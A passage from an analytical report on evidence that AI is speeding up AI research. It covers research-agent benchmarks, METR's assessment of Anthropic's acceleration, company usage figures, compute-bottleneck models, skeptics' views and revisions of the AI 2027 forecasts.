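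The test covers only one invention, which is an important weakness. It also sets a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions would probably not have come up with anything as good as SDPO. The result is strong evidence that these models couldn't reliably produce a leading method on demand, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher.

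### Whole projects and the judgment they need

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the kind it was built to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for GPUs. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

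The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty GPU setups and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale.

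The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. The agents first went wrong when interpreting the early results. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent rejected its ideas after a few weak tests and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Both agents had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the criticisms that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach.

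Both agents also left about 60% of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved these projects. Using inference compute for reasoning did help somewhat, since the same model did a much poorer literature review and wrote worse papers in trial runs with reasoning turned off. Kirgis and colleagues later repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

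Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they have released the reviews, and bias is very unlikely to explain the main complaints, which were about unsuitable data and conclusions that didn't follow. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

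*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment before a project starts. It compared models' choices between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. At a low reasoning setting, Fable 5 agreed on 48%, so thinking longer may have helped. With only 92 pairs, however, chance alone could move a score by about ten points either way.

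In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches matched far less closely. Because the test measures resemblance to human research, an excellent idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

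### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't fully explain why AI did so well on TasteVal and so badly in the project reviews. Opus 4.8, whose papers the reviewers rejected, scored 0.84 on TasteVal (range 0.45 to 1.78), close to the best expert's score. The same model can therefore look nearly as good as a specialist or fail badly, depending on what the test requires.

| Test | Task | Who or what scores it | Human standard | Result |
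|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Complete a well-specified task | A program | Time taken by hired professionals | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| TasteVal | Improve a given score | A program | Best expert with the same budget | 2.3 times the efficiency for Opus 5.5 |
| Epoch AI's invention test | Invent a training method | A program, with checks by staff | A successful published method | 15% of the gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
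| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | The original researchers | A leading conference | 1 and 2 out of 6 for Opus 4.8 |

TasteVal's tasks tell the model exactly what to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much this helps by rewriting four tasks so that the model no longer knew how it would be scored. Both models' efficiency fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked from the original instructions, so the lower scores probably make the models look worse than a fair comparison would. Still, an open research question leaves much more unspecified than these rewritten tasks did.

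Automatic scoring helps models during a test because they can try something, check their score and try again. It also suits reinforcement learning, so automatically scored tests tend to measure the skills that developers have found easiest to train. In the project studied by Kirgis and colleagues, no score could show that the agent's question had become too narrow to interest anyone. An AI reviewer pointed this out, but the agent had to decide how to respond.

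Prior knowledge can make an old discovery look like a new one, as Astra's result on Epoch AI's test shows. The secret tasks in TasteVal and the unpublished questions Kirgis and colleagues used largely avoid this problem, but outsiders can't easily repeat those tests.

The results also depend on who or what judges the work. A scoring program applies the same standard to everyone but can't detect when a high score comes from a trivial trick. Expert reviewers can, but they disagree, and judging a single paper takes a few days of their time. The comparison would be fairer if reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each paper.

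On this evidence, models can do most of the engineering in a typical project, and the best match or beat experts at choosing the next experiment when the goal is explicit. They are much weaker at inventing methods and at recognizing when a project needs a new direction. They therefore fall short of researcher-level AI as defined here, though they may reach it before long. Opus 4.8's 0.84 and Opus 5.5's 2.3 come from models released within the same year, and nobody has published a project review of the newest models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that a company can also benefit from AI that cannot do a researcher's whole job.

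### Compute or method

These tests show what models can do, but not whether those abilities came from more compute or better methods. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic could have changed the training compute, the data, the reinforcement learning tasks or all three. TasteVal's faster trend begins with the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the scores can't show what OpenAI did differently.

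Inference compute is easier to study, because a tester can change it without changing the model. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at four levels of effort and found that its efficiency rose with the number of tokens it used. At the highest level, their software made the model keep thinking while it waited for experiments. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% range for the gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. At the recent rate of progress, waiting about six weeks for a better model would produce the same 1.38-fold gain.

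To separate the effects of training compute and method, a developer would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. It could train three models with today's recipe, using 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and three more with a 2023 recipe and the same amounts of compute. All six would be trained only on data from before the same cutoff date. Together the runs would take about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the estimate for Astra.

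Each model would then get the same agent software, the same number of tokens and the same chip time. The tasks should include automatically scored experiments, inventions published after the cutoff, and open questions that experts grade without knowing who or what wrote the answers. Some tasks should be easier, since the smallest models might otherwise fail everything and leave nothing to compare.

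If models made with either recipe improved steadily toward the human level on inventions and open questions as compute increased, the strict claim that compute alone is enough would gain its first direct support. If the 2023 models levelled off while the newer ones kept improving, better methods would account for much of the progress, which would fit the broad claim. If extra compute and newer methods raised only the automatically scored results, both claims would be in doubt, because effective compute would be growing without producing the judgment a researcher needs.

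## Observations of AI research inside the companies

Finding out how much a company gains from AI that can't do a researcher's whole job requires measuring how quickly the company's models improve. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their researchers use AI, and Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March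 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

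The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes one lucky release a less likely explanation.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI is causing most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Training compute may still have contributed as much to progress as before, but it doesn't explain the speedup, so the result doesn't support the strict claim that compute alone is enough. It is, however, the best evidence so far for the first premise of the indirect claim, that models below researcher level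 can already speed up the search for better methods.

Outsiders can't check the result, though. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that either. The 80% figure is an expert guess based largely on unpublished data.

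METR gives other reasons for caution. Models are nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticized the redactions. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

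### What the companies report

In September 2026, the month it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, so by its own account the company had not reached researcher-level AI.

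OpenAI's figures show that its use of AI agents has grown very rapidly. By mid-August its research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the heaviest tenth of users increased their agent use from about $1,000 a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace of growth for OpenAI's researchers generally, valuing the use at the prices customers pay.

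But these figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and a researcher who starts ten agents and discards nine of the results still uses ten times as much. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of use. Its November update added information about results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If those hours are comparable to METR's, the agents had a time horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's work, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Real tasks inside a company are probably less tidy than METR's.

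Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Patel notes that the share was below 1% in February. Leading means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not do any category of work entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of categories.

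IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it, so the index relies on a model's judgment of its own usefulness. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% stood for working time and Claude did all of that work instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a twofold speedup would have to come from the work people and Claude do together.

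Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

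In a stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement.

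Both companies have an interest in such claims because they sell coding agents, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to investors who would pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But they also have reasons not to exaggerate, since announcing dramatic acceleration invites regulation and questions about their safety measures. Anthropic's public statement in August was more modest than its private one.

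### The indirect claim step by step

In full, the indirect claim says that compute can produce the algorithms it needs:

1. A company uses its chips to run a large number of AI researchers.
2. The AI researchers find better algorithms.
3. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the company can run more or better AI researchers, and the process repeats.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI labor rivals human labor in value, the combined total should grow far faster than it ever has. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the paper estimates that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI labor grows because companies buy more chips, make models cheaper to run and train more capable ones. Matching the value of human labor is the hard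 part, since copying a model doesn't add skills it lacks.

TasteVal and Epoch AI's invention test gave mixed evidence on the second step. Models tested known kinds of improvement very efficiently but didn't invent a leading method. METR's finding suggests this may be enough for a large speedup while people still provide the direction. The third step is the least controversial, since better methods have for years reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

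Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, tries to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Training compute grew at its usual rate, so better algorithms have to account for all of the extra progress. At the growth rates assumed earlier, training compute contributes 0.63 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms 0.48, for a total of 1.11. If overall progress is s times as fast,

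algorithmic speedup = (1.11 × s − 0.63) / 0.48

Developing new algorithms takes both research labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so if compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor must increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup. The table shows what this implies for METR's estimates if the whole speedup is due to AI.

| METR's estimate | Overall speedup | Algorithmic speedup | Increase in research labor |
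|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 times |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4 times |
| Main index | 1.9 | 3.1 | 10 times |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 5.4 | 29 times |

With slightly different inputs, Cotra calculates that labor increases by a factor of 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares the result to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

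Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. It may be luck, since METR's range in the table runs from 1.5 to 29. Self-reports are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in giving calibrated answers.

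### Experiments also need compute

The main objection to the indirect claim is that new algorithms need testing, and tests require chips. Aschenbrenner also considered this the most important bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI to speed up fields such as mathematics, where reasoning or simulation is enough, more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research is between the two, because its experiments run on computers but the important ones can be very large.

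A formula from the AI safety group Redwood Research makes the objection more precise:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labor becomes four times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast, because training compute wouldn't grow any faster. Under this formula, labor can make up for scarce compute, but doubling the speed of software progress with labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor.

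In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the same formula to question METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them K times as many chips. Software progress then becomes K times as fast, and labor contributes 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% the same way attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but training compute is different from experiment compute.

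METR's interviews offer some support for this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one Anthropic researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, and chips for experiments have to be bought or taken from training and serving customers. If each additional chip is much harder to get than the last, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

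Tadepalli's correction weakens the indirect claim less than it might seem, because running the AI and running its experiments both take chips. By Redwood's formula, if AI did all the research labor, a company would do best to use 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 45% for their experiments, and doubling the chips would double the speed of software progress. At that point, more compute would be enough to keep the research going. The correction matters more if the supply of chips stops growing quickly, since AI labor would then have to replace experiments instead of adding to them.

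### Can labor replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, enough labor can replace almost any amount of compute, but if it is below one, progress reaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. Redwood's formula has an elasticity of one. The table uses the formula's weights and keeps experiment compute fixed.

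| Increase in research labor | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.8 times the progress | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 320 times | 45 times | 2.2 times |

In the last column, increasing research labor from ten times its original level to a thousand times would gain a company almost nothing. Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for chips.

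In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, using about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of the same model and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute by the number of operations, labor and compute were good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments it would allow at close to the size of the leading models, the two were complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

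The two versions disagree because they use different prices for computing power. AI companies have shifted their research budgets from salaries toward chips. One version uses the price of an ordinary operation, which has fallen a lot over the years. If companies spend a larger share of their budgets on computing power because it got cheaper, they must be using it in place of researchers. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the size of the leading models, which has risen because those models have grown so quickly. If companies spend a larger share on computing power even though its price has risen, they must find it hard to replace. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and data on four companies' budgets aren't enough to tell.

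Other evidence on this bottleneck is mixed. A small experiment would have revealed the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, but not the advantage of Chinchilla's scaling rule over Kaplan's. AI may also use each experiment more efficiently, which would ease the bottleneck without removing it.

METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold overall speedup, requires algorithms to improve about 3.1 times as fast, which exceeds the ceiling of 2.2 in the last column. If the estimate is right and AI is mostly responsible, then either labor substitutes for experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also increased its experiment compute faster than before. The lower estimate of 1.4, based on models from all developers, requires an algorithmic speedup of only 1.9, which fits all three columns. Anthropic has not published its figures for experiment compute, which would help decide between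 these explanations.

### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, possibly only months, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

Besides the evidence from METR and the companies, Patel relies on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without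 those abilities.

Patel thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, even if no one knows why. Patience and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields could therefore be very useful. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because many had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long texts.

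This is a good answer to critics who say that AI must become original before it can be useful to AI research. The models in TasteVal made progress without any new components. The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. But it may take a run on thousands of chips to learn whether a training method helps at full scale, and chance can make a useless change look good, as it did for both models in Epoch AI's invention test.

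Searching for higher scores may also never produce a researcher's judgment, which no score measures. AI can improve quickly once a field has easy, reliable checks, as happened in mathematics, but it is still unclear how much of AI research has such checks.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve AI. But he doubts that even fully automated research would lead to a runaway increase in AI's abilities. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it appears to be from current data just to sustain itself.

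One way to picture this is to suppose that each improvement in algorithms helps AI to find a further improvement r times as large. If people start the process with an improvement of size 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the chain adds only 11 to 25% to what people contributed. The series simplifies Naam's position, but it shows why a real loop can still fade out.

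Naam thinks the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is weak, because real research is harder than benchmarks and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Companies have had to multiply their resources to maintain a steady pace, so they may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. Naam also argues that there is no sign of runaway acceleration, and takes OpenAI's published data as evidence that the loop is weak.

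Naam published his argument in late September, and METR's report about six weeks later weakens the part about acceleration. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop it from speeding up further within a year. But a single doubling isn't a runaway process. A loop with r well below 1 could produce a doubling if the company suddenly got much more useful models and then settled at a faster pace. To show a runaway process, METR would have to find that the speedup keeps growing. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

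Patel and Naam also disagree less about the first researcher-level system than about what would follow it. Even a loop too weak to run away can make that system arrive sooner. If people and growing compute would otherwise take five years to achieve the necessary algorithmic gains, a loop with an r of 0.2 would reduce that to about four. Naam's argument is a serious problem for Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, which depends on automated research compressing many years of progress into one. But it is compatible with researcher-level AI by 2030, provided that progress on well-specified tasks also brings the ability to choose questions and judge results.

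## Expert surveys and the record of forecasts

Many AI researchers are more doubtful about scaling than Patel is. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025), and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general AI.

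### What the AAAI survey asked

That wording is close to the strict claim that compute alone is enough. It sets no date and leaves out any new methods. Someone who expects better methods by 2030 could answer "very unlikely" and still expect general AI by then. Aschenbrenner could have given that answer, since he thought pretraining would plateau without a new approach. The survey therefore counts against the strict claim, at least for general AI, but doesn't conflict with forecasts that general AI will arrive soon.

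Respondents may also have understood "current approaches" differently. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, while the first reasoning models were coming out. A respondent who took the phrase to mean only larger pretraining runs was rejecting much less than one who took it to mean neural networks in general, whose answer would also count against the broad claim.

Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Participants chose which topics to answer, with slightly over 55% answering the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If the questions on general AI drew a share in that range, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people's answers. Few of them would have seen the companies' unreleased models, but most had less money at stake than the companies' staff.

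### What the skeptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", according to Fortune (2025). He has long argued that AI needs to plan using an internal model of the physical world, learned largely from video and other sensory data. The AAAI panel was similarly concerned that AI lacks a deeper understanding of physical reality, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel's chapter on embodied AI adds that writers leave out everyday knowledge that all their readers share, and that passive observation mostly teaches correlations, not causes. About three-quarters of those who answered the survey's questions on embodiment thought it was important for the future of AI research.

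LeCun's objection is stronger against general AI than against researcher-level AI, because an AI researcher's experiments run on computers, where an agent can change something and see what happens. He could be right about household robots even if language models learn to do AI research.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Many of AAAI's respondents share his view, with 62% saying that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. But Marcus has a poor record on AI's progress in mathematics. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted that progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", and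 14 months later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Marcus's broader theory is harder to judge. An agent that writes and runs a program already combines a neural network with a symbolic tool, but such tools are decades old, and most of the recent improvement has been in the networks.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that after several years of scaling, the field was returning to an "age of research". He thinks today's models generalize much worse than people, so they need far more examples to learn a skill and may fail when a situation changes slightly. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, which puts his earliest date in late 2030. Nobody has yet found a way to make models generalize as well as people, and in published experiments, methods that reduce the data a model needs close only a small part of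 the gap.

François Chollet has also argued that bigger pretraining runs are not enough. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he created the ARC puzzles to test it. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Several generations of larger language models made little progress on them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved most of the original set by reasoning at length about each puzzle. That fits Chollet's view, but the new method arrived quickly and built on language models.

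All four skeptics reject the strict claim, though none thinks compute is useless. They disagree with supporters of the broad claim about how hard the missing methods will be to find. If learning as efficiently as a person takes a rare discovery on the scale of the Transformer, the usual pace of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to when that discovery will come. If a series of ordinary improvements is enough, AI could reach the level of a human researcher by 2030 even if the skeptics are right about the limits of today's models.

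Company leaders have mostly offered dates. In early 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing toward general AI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said general AI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune observes that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. Amodei's earliest date, which he offered only as a possibility, looks too early, because by Anthropic's own measure Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026.

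### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and his co-authors have revised their forecasts several times and explained why.

*AI 2027* presented 2027 as the single most likely year for general AI, not as a date by which it was more likely than not. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The group replied that it had never been confident of 2027, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts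 Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Its dates had become later, but by less than the headlines suggested.

Most of their revisions concern an "automated coder", which is less capable than researcher-level AI but so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November they switched to a "superhuman AI researcher", which exceeds researcher-level AI because a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

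| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
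| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. At his new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

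By August the authors had found a method they liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. If AI doubles an engineer's speed, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1. They assume that this gain grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a twofold speedup in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and a 20-fold speedup for an automated coder:

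time needed = 5 months × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting speedup, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in an April survey, but they may have overestimated it, as engineers did in an earlier METR study. The table applies the same formula to different starting speedups and to a faster doubling time derived from Anthropic's surveys.

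| Speedup in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 times | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that his estimates based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue all gave about the same date. The estimates are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for all three and the same model of AI progress combines them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

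Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compare real events with their AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By August they put it at 70 to 90%. AI's contribution to AI research lagged well behind the other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then reversed that picture. If AI caused 80% of a twofold speedup, as METR guessed, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8, calculated on a logarithmic scale). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. They all now thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody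 deliberately slowed progress.

That revision came out quickly, with a warning of possible errors in the modeling, and it relies mainly on one heavily redacted assessment. At the low end of METR's range, a total speedup of 1.3 times, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.2. Todd had estimated about the same speedup from AI in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* At that time, the group's model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, put the start of a takeoff about two years away. METR's range therefore allows for a date much later than 2027.

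### Todd's scoring of other forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

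| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
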